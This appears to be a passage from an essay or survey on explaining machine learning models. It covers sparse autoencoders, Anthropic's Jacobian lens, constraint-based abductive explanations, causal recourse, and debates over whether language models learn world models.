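If S is positive for most pictures of zebras, stripes generally make the network more likely to answer "zebra". This method can find only concepts that somebody thought of and collected examples for. Similarly, the pneumonia model could not show the effect of treatment unless someone added treatment as a feature.

Sparse autoencoders do not need a list of concepts. They are small networks that learn to rebuild the activations of a larger one from a few directions at a time:

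a ≈ b + c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + cₘdₘ

Here b is a fixed starting point, the d's are directions and the c's are their strengths, none of them negative. Training minimizes

‖a − rebuilt a‖² + λ · (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₘ)

The second term keeps almost all the strengths at zero for any one input. There are usually many more directions than neurons, so the method might find separate directions for cats and for cars where a single neuron responds to both. But each direction comes with only a number, so someone still has to find out what, if anything, it means.

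Large networks can have far too many neurons and directions for people to name, so researchers ask a language model to do it:

1. They collect passages of text in which a unit (a neuron or direction) is strongly active.
2. A language model reads the passages, together with the unit's activity, and proposes a short name.
3. A language model that sees only the name predicts the unit's activity on new passages.
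4. The score of the name is the correlation between the predicted and the actual activity.

Suppose the proposed names for a unit are "sports balls" and "round things":

| Phrase in the text | Actual activity | Predicted from "sports balls" | Predicted from "round things" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis ball | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Football | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Orange | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Wheel | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Cat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
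| Correlation | | 0.99 | 0.45 |

"Sports balls" is clearly the better name, but both names would have received the same score if the researchers had left out the orange and the wheel.

The labeller supplies the knowledge of the world here. Its label depends on the fact that people play sports with footballs and not with oranges, which it learned from human writing. The unit's activity is only a column of numbers. The content requirement allows this, because a name can be accurate no matter who proposed it. But it would be a mistake to attribute all of the labeller's knowledge of sports to the network. Clancey later corrected a similar mistake in his own account of MYCIN's knowledge.

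A high score also does not show that the network uses the unit to produce its output. To find out, researchers have to change the unit's activity and see whether the output changes.

### Reading words inside a language model

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic combined such tests with a method for naming directions in the company's Claude models. The method, called the Jacobian lens, takes the names from the model's own vocabulary and needs no separate labeller.

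A language model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words, and its last step gives every token a score as the possible next one. The lens estimates how activations h in an earlier layer tend to affect these scores. Gurnee and colleagues first calculate

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

which measures how a small change in h would change the activations in the final layer, at the same position in the text or later. They average over many positions in 1,000 texts, because they want to know what h generally disposes the model to say and not just its effect in one text. They then compute

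softmax(W · norm(J h))

where W is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final activations into token scores, norm rescales the numbers and softmax turns them into shares that add up to 1. The tokens with the largest shares form a short list of words that describes h.

In one test, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the lens in the middle layers, although it was in neither the text nor the answer. When they replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. This is very close to the counterfactual explanation Browne and Swift had imagined with their hubcap neuron, one in terms of a concept inside the network.

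The direction for "spider" might have partly encoded the answer, 8. To check, Gurnee and colleagues compared swapping the intermediate concept with swapping the answer itself. Swapping the concept took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the sequence of layers, which suggests that the model identifies the animal before it works out the number of legs. On 50 questions of this kind, swapping the intermediate concept produced the matching answer in 54 per cent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70 per cent with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

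A concept should also be useful for more than one question. If China replaces France in the model's internal representation, the model should give a different capital, language and continent. Gurnee and colleagues made 192 such swaps with countries, months, animals and number words. The expected answer ranked first in 76 of them, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. The swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The researchers suggest that the model may handle small numbers in some other way, or that the lens may have the wrong directions for them.

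The words in the lens account for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the model's activity, after correcting for chance, but this part matters a great deal for reasoning in several steps. For 90 questions, the researchers represented the intermediate concept without using the lens, then split this representation into the part that the lens could express and a much larger remainder. Swapping the first part changed the answer as expected in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28 per cent, and in only 6 per cent when the researchers also stopped it from affecting the part that the lens could express.

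Another experiment shows why a name is not enough. The model read passages in Spanish and carried out several tasks, and the researchers swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French":

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Continues in Spanish | Continues in Spanish |
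| Say whether the passage changes language partway (it does) | Yes | Yes |

"Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all these tasks. Someone who looked only at the lens might therefore conclude that the model continued in Spanish because it had represented the language as Spanish. This explanation is plausible but not faithful, because the continuation stayed in Spanish after the swap. The experiment used only eight passages, but the pattern was nearly the same in all of them.

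Some of a model's processing does not appear as words in the lens. When the model continued texts with lines of a certain length, it broke its own lines at about the right place, but almost no numbers appeared in the lens. When the model was asked how long a line was, numbers did appear. Replacing those in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed one answer from 46 to 65, but the same replacement did not affect where the model broke its lines. The model evidently uses information about line length that cannot be read as words through the lens, much as an image classifier may use patterns that people have no name for.

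Gurnee and colleagues call the lens an imperfect tool. In its basic form it finds only concepts that fit into a single token, and its output in roughly the first third of the layers is mostly uninterpretable. They estimate that about 25 of its directions are active at a time, but these may overlap in meaning. The blog post *No Space Like J-Space* reports that the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene puts the number of distinct concepts at perhaps six.

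Dehaene made this point in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), a commentary he wrote with Lionel Naccache. Anthropic invited them to write it, according to its *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They had several exchanges with Jack Lindsey, one of the researchers, and the team revised its report partly in response to their questions. Their commentary is therefore informed criticism, but not an independent test of the results.

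Even where the lens works well, it outputs only a list of words. The word "spider" helps explain why the model answered 8, but only to someone who already knows that spiders spin webs and have eight legs. The swap shows that the answer depends on this concept, but neither the word nor the swap explains why spiders have eight legs.

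## What changes when background knowledge is added

LIME and SHAP can run a model on impossible combinations of features, such as a pregnant man, because nothing in their calculations rules them out. Several groups of researchers have tried to improve explanations by adding knowledge of the subject. The simplest addition is a list of these combinations. More ambitious additions specify what causes what, or how the concepts in a field relate to each other.

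### Features that guarantee an output

Some methods treat explaining a model as a logic problem. An **abductive explanation** is a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the output, whatever values the other features take. "Minimal" means that removing any feature from the set would break the guarantee. A **contrastive explanation** is a minimal set of features that could change the output if their values changed and the other features stayed the same.

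Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, illustrate both with simplified census records. Their model predicts whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year, and it uses the first of these rules that applies:

1. If the person is married, predict at least $50,000.
2. If the person is male and not a husband, predict less.
3. Otherwise, predict at least $50,000.

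For example, the second rule applies to a man whose marital status is "separated" and whose relationship (his place in a family) is "not in family", so the model predicts less than $50,000. The abductive explanation is {Status, Relationship, Sex}. All three features are necessary, because the output would be different for a married person, a husband or a woman. Each of the three is also a contrastive explanation by itself. His education, occupation and working hours appear in neither kind of explanation.

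In symbols, let f be the model, v the actual case and c its output. A set X is an abductive explanation if it is a minimal set for which

∀x: (xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X) → f(x) = c

and Y is a contrastive explanation if it is a minimal set for which

∃x: (xᵢ = vᵢ for all i not in Y) and f(x) ≠ c

Every abductive explanation shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation. Otherwise, someone could change the output without changing any feature in the abductive explanation, even though those features guarantee the output.

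### Ruling out impossible cases

The word "abductive" comes from an older field of logic. According to *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020), an explanation in that field is a set of hypotheses that, combined with background knowledge, entails the observation. The two formulas above contain no background knowledge, so x ranges over every combination of values, including one in which a wife is male.

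Yu and colleagues put the knowledge back as background constraints, which are statements that rule out combinations held to be impossible. If φ(x) means that x obeys all the constraints, the formulas become

∀x: (xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X) → [φ(x) → f(x) = c]

∃x: (xᵢ = vᵢ for all i not in Y) and φ(x) and f(x) ≠ c

In the census example, the constraint is that every man who is not in a family is separated. The abductive explanation shrinks to {Relationship, Sex} because these two features now determine the man's marital status, so the first rule cannot apply.

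The constraint also invalidates {Status} as a contrastive explanation. It relied on a married man who is not in a family, and the constraint says there are none. Yu and colleagues replace it with {Status, Relationship}, which means that the man would have to become both married and a husband. With only this constraint, that is not quite right. If his relationship alone changed to "husband", the third rule would apply and the output would change, since nothing yet rules out a separated husband. Their answer is correct if one adds a second rule, which they derive elsewhere from the same sample of records, that husbands are married:

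| Constraints | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| None | {Status, Relationship, Sex} | {Status}, {Relationship}, {Sex} |
| Men not in a family are separated | {Relationship, Sex} | {Relationship}, {Sex} |
| The same, and husbands are married | {Relationship, Sex}, {Status, Sex} | {Status, Relationship}, {Sex} |

Constraints generally shorten abductive explanations and lengthen contrastive ones. An abductive explanation must guarantee the output in every possible case it covers. Constraints reduce the number of possible cases, so an explanation that held without them still holds, and part of it may now be enough. A contrastive explanation needs at least one possible case with a different output. Constraints can remove such cases but not add them, so reaching one may take more changes. Yu and colleagues prove that every abductive explanation found without constraints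 contains one that holds with them, and that every contrastive explanation found with constraints contains one that holds without them.

A constraint can also produce an abductive explanation that has nothing in common with the old one. Suppose a motion needs two votes out of three, and A and B vote for it while C votes against. Without constraints, the explanation for the motion passing is {A, B}. Now add the constraint that C votes against a motion only when both of the others support it. C's vote against the motion then guarantees that A and B voted for it and that it passed, so {C} is an abductive explanation.

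### Mining the constraints from data

Yu and colleagues generate the constraints automatically. Their program deletes the column that the model is supposed to predict, then searches for short if-then rules that predict each remaining feature without exception in the training data. In the main experiments they used rules with at most five parts, and had almost 2,000 per dataset on average.

They started with 24 public datasets and divided the numerical features into four, five or six intervals, which gave them 62 versions. On each one they trained a decision list, a set of boosted trees (small decision trees whose outputs are added up) and a neural network with simplified weights. The table gives the average number of features in the smallest explanation for some of these models:

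| Data and model | Abductive, before and after | Contrastive, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Census income, decision list | 7.46 → 3.65 | 1.00 → 1.60 |
| Census income, boosted trees | 5.02 → 2.84 | 1.10 → 2.13 |
| Census income, neural network | 7.51 → 3.00 | 1.40 → 2.15 |
| Recidivism, decision list | 9.51 → 5.58 | 1.00 → 1.23 |
| Lending, boosted trees | 1.99 → 1.80 | 1.00 → 2.04 |

In extreme cases, adding background knowledge shrank an abductive explanation from 17 features to 2 and expanded a contrastive one from 1 to 15. Without it, changing a single feature often seems enough to reverse a prediction, but only because the method allows combinations of features that no real person could have.

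Yu and colleagues also used the constraints to check LIME, SHAP and Anchor, a method from LIME's developers that outputs conditions meant to suffice for a prediction. For LIME and SHAP, they took the features that counted towards the output and tested whether these guaranteed it. The table shows how often the explanations passed:

| Method | Decision lists | Boosted trees | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
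| LIME | 6% → 31% | 38% → 61% | 8% → 48% |
| SHAP | 49% → 92% | 73% → 94% | 59% → 95% |
| Anchor | 24% → 74% | 14% → 73% | 7% → 70% |

Adding the constraints did not change the explanations. They passed more often because the constraints ruled out many of the cases that had counted against them. A long list of features also passes this test more easily than a short one, and most of the explanations that passed were much longer than necessary. LIME and SHAP measure how much features contribute, so failing the test does not make their numbers wrong.

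The experiment involved no users. Yu and colleagues define interpretability as conciseness and assume that people find shorter explanations easier to understand. Their networks were also small, with at most 64 units per layer. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) reports that formal methods of this kind did not scale to neural networks in practice.

### Whether mined rules are knowledge of the world

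One objection is that these constraints come from the same records as the model, so they may be no better than Hempel's generalization about the bald school board, which was true of every member but gave no reason to expect the next member to be bald.

The constraint in the census example is false in general, since many men who are not in a family are divorced, widowed or have never married. It holds for the six people in the paper's sample table, but only one of them is a man who is not in a family, and his prediction is the one that needs explaining.

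The shorter explanation still holds in most cases. It requires only that men outside a family are not married, because the model treats separated, divorced and single men alike. This weaker statement is much closer to the truth, though a husband who lives apart from his wife might be an exception. If the records list him as married and not in a family, the model predicts at least $50,000, so {Relationship, Sex} does not guarantee the lower prediction.

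A false constraint does more damage when the person whose output is being explained violates it. For example, the constraint rules out a divorced man who is not in a family. For such a man, the constrained formula is true of {Status, Relationship, Sex} for any output, because no possible case could refute it. The theorems avoid this by assuming that the person satisfies every constraint.

Yu and colleagues tested their rules on held-out data and found them about 99 per cent accurate on average. This figure is less reassuring than it sounds because they measure accuracy by how many test cases violate a rule, so a rule counts as correct for everyone it does not apply to. A rule that applies to 2 per cent of people would score 99 per cent even if it were wrong about half of them. The rules are also numerous, and a new case that violates just under 1 per cent of nearly 2,000 rules violates about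 18. The violations may be concentrated in a few unusual cases or datasets, but the averages are no reason to assume that a typical new person satisfies every rule.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may fail on unseen cases, and suggest discarding those that do badly on test data. They also have a program that removes rules one at a time to find which ones an explanation needs. For the separated man, it would list the rule about men outside a family, and a user could reject it, in which case the knowledge of the world would come from the user. Their method of computing explanations also works with constraints from any source, so an expert could write them instead.

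Even a true constraint provides only a limited kind of knowledge. "Only women can be pregnant" rules out some patients but gives no information about causes. Such constraints can improve an explanation of the model by confining it to cases that could arise, but they do not explain why separated men earn less, if that is true.

### Redundant reasons and hidden discrimination

Later work showed that ruling out impossible cases is not enough. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, point out that a feature can then count as an explanation even though the model never uses it. Suppose a program approves a drug for everyone who is not pregnant, with the constraint that only women can be pregnant. Being a man guarantees approval, so {Sex} is an abductive explanation for a male patient's approval, although the program does not look at sex.

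The number of such explanations can be very large. Suppose a program admits students if a box marked "passed overall" is ticked, and a school ticks this box exactly when a student has passed at least 10 of 20 tests. For a student who passed all 20, passing any ten of the tests guarantees admission, so there are 184,756 abductive explanations in addition to the one that mentions the box.

Cooper and Amgoud choose between explanations by their coverage, the set of possible cases an explanation applies to. They discard an explanation if another covers all the same cases and more. "Not pregnant" covers every man and also the women who are not pregnant, so it replaces "male". Likewise, "passed overall" replaces all 184,756 sets of tests.

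This correction takes a lot of computation. Checking that a set of features guarantees an output is already hard, and checking that no other explanation has greater coverage is, as far as anyone knows, considerably harder. Looking only at the cases in a dataset makes both checks fast, but it in effect adds the constraint that no other cases exist, so the resulting explanations may be false elsewhere. Cooper and Amgoud give the example of a program that classifies animals. If the dataset has no platypus, the checks can allow the explanations that a mouse is a mammal because it gives milk and that an eagle is not one because it lays eggs. The platypus does both, so at least one of these features cannot guarantee the classification.

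Constraints also affect whether a decision looks discriminatory. In *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features*, Cooper and Bousdira (2026) count a decision as fair if it has an explanation without protected features such as sex or race, after discarding explanations with less coverage. In one of their examples, a free training course is open to people who are neither employed nor on maternity leave. Without constraints, the explanation for admitting someone has to mention maternity leave, which is a protected feature. But only employed people can be on maternity leave, so not having a job is enough to explain the admission, and the decision counts as fair.

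Ignoring constraints can also hide discrimination. Suppose an adoption agency approves a couple in two situations:

- the child is of the same race as both parents;
- the child is of a different race from either parent, but the parents are of the same race as each other.

Cooper and Bousdira treat it as legitimate to match the child with the parents, but not to ask whether the parents match each other. If all three people are of the same race, the explanation without constraints is that the child matches both parents, which seems acceptable. But if both parents are of the same race as the child, they must be of the same race as each other. Given this constraint, the agency approves exactly those couples whose members match, so it rejects every mixed-race couple. The match with the child still guarantees approval, but "the parents match" covers more cases and replaces it as the explanation.

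The adoption constraint follows from what "same race" means in the example, so confirming it requires no data. Other constraints depend on the law. One of Cooper and Bousdira's examples assumes legislation that allows only women to take three months of parental leave. If the law changed, explanations that relied on this constraint could become wrong even if the program stayed the same.

### Advice that takes causes into account

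Wachter and colleagues searched for counterfactual explanations without a causal model. This matters if people treat the result as advice, because changing one thing often changes others. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, try to find the easiest action that would reverse a decision once the action's consequences are included. They call such an action "recourse."

In their main example, a bank grants a loan if

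salary + 5 × savings ≥ $225,000

The applicant earns $75,000 a year and has savings of $25,000, which gives a score of $200,000. If her savings stayed the same, she would need a raise of $25,000. Alternatively, she could save another $5,000. But suppose that people in her position save 30 per cent of their salary:

savings = 0.3 × salary + u

The number u stands for everything else that affects her savings. The effect of a $10,000 raise can then be worked out in three steps:

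1. Find u from her present situation. It is 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = 2,500.
2. Set her salary to the new value, $85,000.
3. Calculate her savings again with the same u. They are 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = 28,000.

The score is now 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000, which is just enough. Each extra dollar of salary adds 1 to the score directly and 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 through savings, so she needs a raise of 25,000 / 2.5 = $10,000. Karimi and colleagues measure effort by dividing each change by the range of the feature in the data. On this scale, the raise takes about half as much effort as saving another $5,000.

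They simply assumed the causal model in this example. If it is wrong, the advice can fail:

| What the applicant does | Salary | Savings | Score | Loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $75,000 | $25,000 | $200,000 | No |
| Earns $25,000 more and saves none of it | $100,000 | $25,000 | $225,000 | Yes |
| Earns $10,000 more and saves 30 per cent of it | $85,000 | $28,000 | $225,000 | Yes |
| Earns $10,000 more and saves none of it | $85,000 | $25,000 | $210,000 | No |

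In a second test, Karimi and colleagues used real German credit records. They drew up a causal graph of sex, age, credit amount and repayment period, and estimated the equations by linear regression. A 32-year-old man had asked for $1,938 over 24 months, and the model classified him as a risky customer. The counterfactual method suggested waiting six years. The causal method suggested applying a year later for $800 less. According to the fitted equations, these changes would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. By their measure, the causal advice took 42 per cent less effort than the counterfactual advice. Across 50 rejected applicants, the counterfactual advice took on average 39 per cent more effort than the causal advice with one type of model and 65 per cent more with another.

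These comparisons assume that the fitted equations are true. The causal method chooses the easiest action under those equations, so it could not have done worse. Nobody followed real applicants to see whether they got credit.

Regression also cannot show whether a raise would increase someone's savings. Older people might have higher salaries and, separately, have had more years to save. Savings would then rise with salary in the records, and a regression on these two features could produce a figure like 0.3 even if people spent every raise they got. Adding age to the regression might help, but someone would have to know that age matters.

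Karimi and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely know the true causal model. They reply that ignoring causes is also an assumption about causes, because it treats every feature as something that can change without affecting the others. In the loan example, this assumption only makes the applicant do more than she needs to, but it can also produce advice that fails. A team that moves a rice field 100 metres uphill to improve its predicted yield may find the new site about 1 °C colder, and the prediction may not improve. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) takes a probabilistic approach to the problem of not knowing the true model.

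An equation for savings, unlike a background constraint, describes what would happen if somebody intervened, as Woodward requires of an explanation. If the equation is true, it explains why a smaller raise would be enough. The knowledge of what an intervention would do comes from the people who chose the graph and judged that the regression measured an effect.

### Simpler trees with the help of an ontology

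Knowledge of the world can also help people understand an explanation. *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations* (Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues, 2021) extends Trepan, an algorithm that imitates a neural network with a decision tree. The extended version, Trepan Reloaded, uses an ontology (a formal description of the concepts in a field and how they are related) when it extracts the tree.

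Confalonieri and colleagues tested the trees on people, which Yu and colleagues and Karimi and colleagues did not do. They measured participants' speed, accuracy and confidence, how easy participants found the trees, and how similar their answers were when given in their own words. They report that people understood the trees from Trepan Reloaded significantly better than ordinary Trepan trees on all of these measures. The new trees imitated the networks almost as accurately as the ordinary ones.

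The study measured how well people understood the trees, not the networks. A tree can be easy to read and still show the wrong reasons for a network's output, like the imitation model in Rudin's example. In Swartout's XPLAIN, the domain model helped to produce the program itself, but an ontology added after training can only make the description of a network clearer, because the network computed its outputs without it.

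## Whether language models know enough of the world to explain it

Language models learn from a large share of what people have written, including medical textbooks, physics lectures and articles about the pneumonia project. Like any trained system, they have access only to their data, but those data describe hospitals, planets and spiders. To show that these models lack knowledge of the world, a critic has to argue that descriptions of the world are not enough to provide it.

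### The octopus on the telegraph cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, make this argument ("NLU" is short for natural language understanding). They distinguish form, which is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, from meaning, which is a relation:

M ⊆ E × I

Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between expressions and communicative intents, the things outside language that speakers use expressions to convey. To understand an expression is to work out the intent behind it. A model that learns only by predicting text receives expressions but no intents, so they think it cannot learn how the two pair up.

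In Bender and Koller's illustration, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and telegraph each other through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place, and it handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often wrote this when A mentioned ropes and nails. Then a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus cannot help, because it has no idea what "bear" and "sticks" refer to.

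The story combines a claim that the octopus understands neither A's messages nor its own replies with a prediction that its answers will go wrong once A asks about something new. The claim matters under the explainer requirement, and the prediction matters under the content requirement. If B had once explained why coconuts float, the octopus could repeat the explanation without understanding it, and the explanation would be just as true.

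Bender and Koller tried the bear message on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" The reply shows how poor GPT-2 was, but it is not evidence about the models of 2026.

*To Dissect an Octopus* traces the debate back to a blog post and a long Twitter discussion in 2018. One reply to Bender and Koller is that relations between words carry information about relations between things. Someone with only a table of distances between cities can draw an accurate map of them, though without knowing which way is north or whether the map is a mirror image. Text contains many facts of this kind. Pu (2023), in *Generation of Explanations for Logic Reasoning*, studied sentences such as "He could not lift a chair, let alone a sofa", which make sense only to someone who knows that a sofa is harder to lift. GPT-3.5 identified such unstated comparisons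 about as well as the best system trained for the task. It had more trouble recognizing and classifying the arguments, and its explanations improved significantly when Pu supplied outside information at each step.

Another reply is that a model's words can inherit their reference from the people who wrote its training data. The philosopher Hilary Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, but he argued that his word "elm" still referred to elms because other English speakers could tell them apart. If the same holds for a model's output, its sentences about elms are true or false like anyone else's. That would be enough to meet the content requirement, but inherited reference does not make the sentences true.

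A third reply is that many current systems fall outside the argument. Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings of text. Developers now also train models on images and on feedback about their answers, and let them run programs. Bender and Koller also describe a model that learns from Java code without receiving any program's inputs and outputs, but a model that can run the code receives both. It can also change one line and run the program again, which yields the kind of information about interventions that Woodward requires of an explanation. Images help less because, like text, they are records. Lipton's image classifier mistook other orange things for basketballs even though it was trained on many images of basketballs.

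### Maps inside networks

These replies show that a model could learn about the world, but not how much any model has learned. Researchers have studied this using small artificial worlds that they know completely, such as the board game Othello. Li and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on lists of Othello moves, without giving it a picture of the board. They then used a probe, a simple model trained to predict the board from the network's activations, and found that the activations contained the positions of the pieces. Gurnee and Tegmark used probes on language models and found something like a map of the world, and similar information about dates.

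These early results made it hard to argue that networks store only sequences of words. But Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that many things can be read from a network's activations, and a probe cannot show which of them the network uses.

In an earlier study, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa and others trained transformers on taxi rides through Manhattan. The networks received an origin, a destination and the turns so far, and had to predict the next turn. The best network, trained on random routes, made legal turns 99 per cent of the time. The researchers then reconstructed the street map that its routes implied, keeping the real intersections and adding a false street only when a route could not be drawn without one. The map still included streets with physically impossible orientations. The network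 also did much worse when the researchers forced the taxi off its course on three quarters of its moves. They concluded that the network was very far from recovering the true map.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the inside of the same kind of network and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They looked for a direction in its activations for each of 4,516 intersections, and could read 99.6 per cent of the intersections with at least 90 per cent accuracy. For 99.4 per cent, they could also read from the direction exactly which moves were legal there. To test for streets, they inserted the direction for one intersection, fed in a move and checked which other intersection became more active. The correct intersection ranked first for 76.6 per cent of streets and in the top five for 93.3 per cent.

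The network also uses this map. Beckmann and colleagues changed the taxi's encoded position to an intersection next to its destination. For 99.3 per cent of the intersections they could test, the network's next turn fitted the false position in at least one test situation. A separate part of the activations encodes the direction of the destination. Without that part, the network still made legal turns but rarely reached distant places.

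On this account, the impossible streets appear because the network sometimes represents its position incorrectly. It represents thousands of intersections as directions packed into a small part of the available space, so they overlap, and activating one partly activates others. The training rides started 9 moves from their goal, but the rides in the map test had a median length of 32 moves. On long rides, the signal for the true position weakened relative to the noise, and a wrong intersection could replace it. Illegal moves occurred on 8.5 per cent of rides in this test, and on 25.6 per cent when the researchers forced detours. Removing the noise reduced the probability of an illegal move by 63 to 90 per cent, depending on the type of failure.

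This is good evidence that a network can give bad routes and still contain a map. It is weaker evidence that the map is "highly faithful", as Beckmann and colleagues call it, because nearly a quarter of the streets failed the stricter test. They also needed the real map of Manhattan to find the one in the network. The network outputs only turns, so a passenger could not learn from it that a street is closed, or why.

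Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions, so a network that confuses two of them will often still make a legal turn. Vafa and colleagues had found something similar in Othello. Their transformer's top-ranked move was legal 99.9 per cent of the time. When they retrained networks to output the whole board, the boards often contained mistakes but allowed exactly the right moves.

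They also tested whether a network treats two move sequences alike when both lead to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.70, no better than an identical network never trained on Othello, which scored 0.71. But Othello training did help with some new tasks. After further training to judge which player had more pieces, the transformer was right 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for the network without Othello training. The transformer had therefore learned a good deal about the board from predicting moves, but mostly what it needed to predict them.

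### Orbits without gravity

A map describes a city but does not explain much about it. Planetary orbits are a better test, because Kepler could predict them by fitting ellipses before Newton explained them with a force:

F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts orbits has also learned this law.

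They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (R² is the share of variation that a prediction accounts for). They then trained it further to output the force on a planet and applied symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to its answers. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all wrong. One was

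F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · m₁))

and three of the five did not mention distance at all. A planet's orbit reveals very little about the planet's own mass, but the researchers had given the network two true force values from each test system, so only the distance still varied. A much simpler method that received the true masses and positions recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

The results show that what the network learned about orbits did not carry over to forces. The strange formulas do not mean that the network contained five strange laws, because symbolic regression always returns some formula, and here it was limited to a short list of operations that included sines and cosines.

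Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the reason. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each as a separate word, so the network had to learn which intervals were next to each other, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training, which stopped small errors from building up. The network then predicted orbits well. It had arrived at Kepler's method, with the dimensions of the ellipse encoded almost perfectly in its activations (R² about 0.998).

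To get Newton's, they let the network see only the last two positions. The reason is that, for a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 · (current position) − (previous position) + acceleration · Δt²

Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse well, but they supply everything in this equation except the acceleration, which depends on the force. A network given only two positions therefore has to work out the force, and Liu and colleagues could read it from the network's activations with an R² of about 0.999. With 100 positions, the R² was about 0.9. That network fitted ellipses and predicted orbits more accurately, so someone who judged the two by their predictions would have preferred it.

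This experiment shows that an ordinary transformer can represent a force. But the people who set the limit of two positions already knew that Newton's equation needs only two. The test was also easier than the original, because every planet orbited a sun of the same mass, so the network never had to learn how mass affects the force. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their network does not output Newton's equations, and that they found the force only because they knew to look for it.

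Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three language models that were among the best in mid-2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun at the origin, together with a number for ten of them, and had to fill in the rest. The prompt did not mention that the numbers were forces. Someone who suspected this could multiply each number by the squared distance from the sun. For two of the entries in the sample prompt, this gives

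728.26 × 0.000029077 ≈ 0.0212

728.21 × 0.000029093 ≈ 0.0212

Dividing 0.0212 by the squared distance at any other time gives the missing number. Most of the models' answers were poor, although all three could surely have written out Newton's law if asked. The test used only five solar systems and models that are now more than a year old, so it does not show how current models would do.

### Stating a concept and applying it

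*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) directly studies this gap between stating and applying. People misunderstand a concept in only a limited number of ways, so a teacher can infer from a student's answers to a few questions that the student understands it. Mancoridis and colleagues use "keystone" for a smallest set of questions that a person can answer correctly only by understanding the concept. A model that can misunderstand in ways no person does might answer the keystone questions correctly and still get the concept wrong. They call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

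In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme and, when asked, answered that the word did not rhyme.

The researchers used definitions as their keystone. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the haiku, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy, and judged 94.2 per cent of the definitions correct. Where a model's definition was correct, they asked it to decide whether something was an example of the concept, to produce an example under certain constraints, and to edit a text so that it became or stopped being an example. The table shows how often some of the models failed:

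| Model | Recognizing an example | Producing an example | Editing an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven models | 28% | 40% | 40% |

Mancoridis and colleagues double the failure rates for recognizing examples, so that 1 corresponds to guessing. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that this makes the results look worse than they are. But the post halves all three columns, although the paper doubled only the one for recognizing examples, so the post's failure rates for producing and editing examples are too low.

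The post's other objections are stronger. Students often memorize definitions without being able to use them, so a correct definition does not prove understanding in people either. The study also had no human comparison group, so it does not establish how often people would fail the same tasks. Its appendix gives only examples of mistakes that someone who understood the concept would not make. The psychology examples came from 40 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and experts might reasonably disagree about some of them. Even so, the post expresses doubt that people would fail 20 to 30 per cent of the time and accepts the results as some evidence that models generalize badly.

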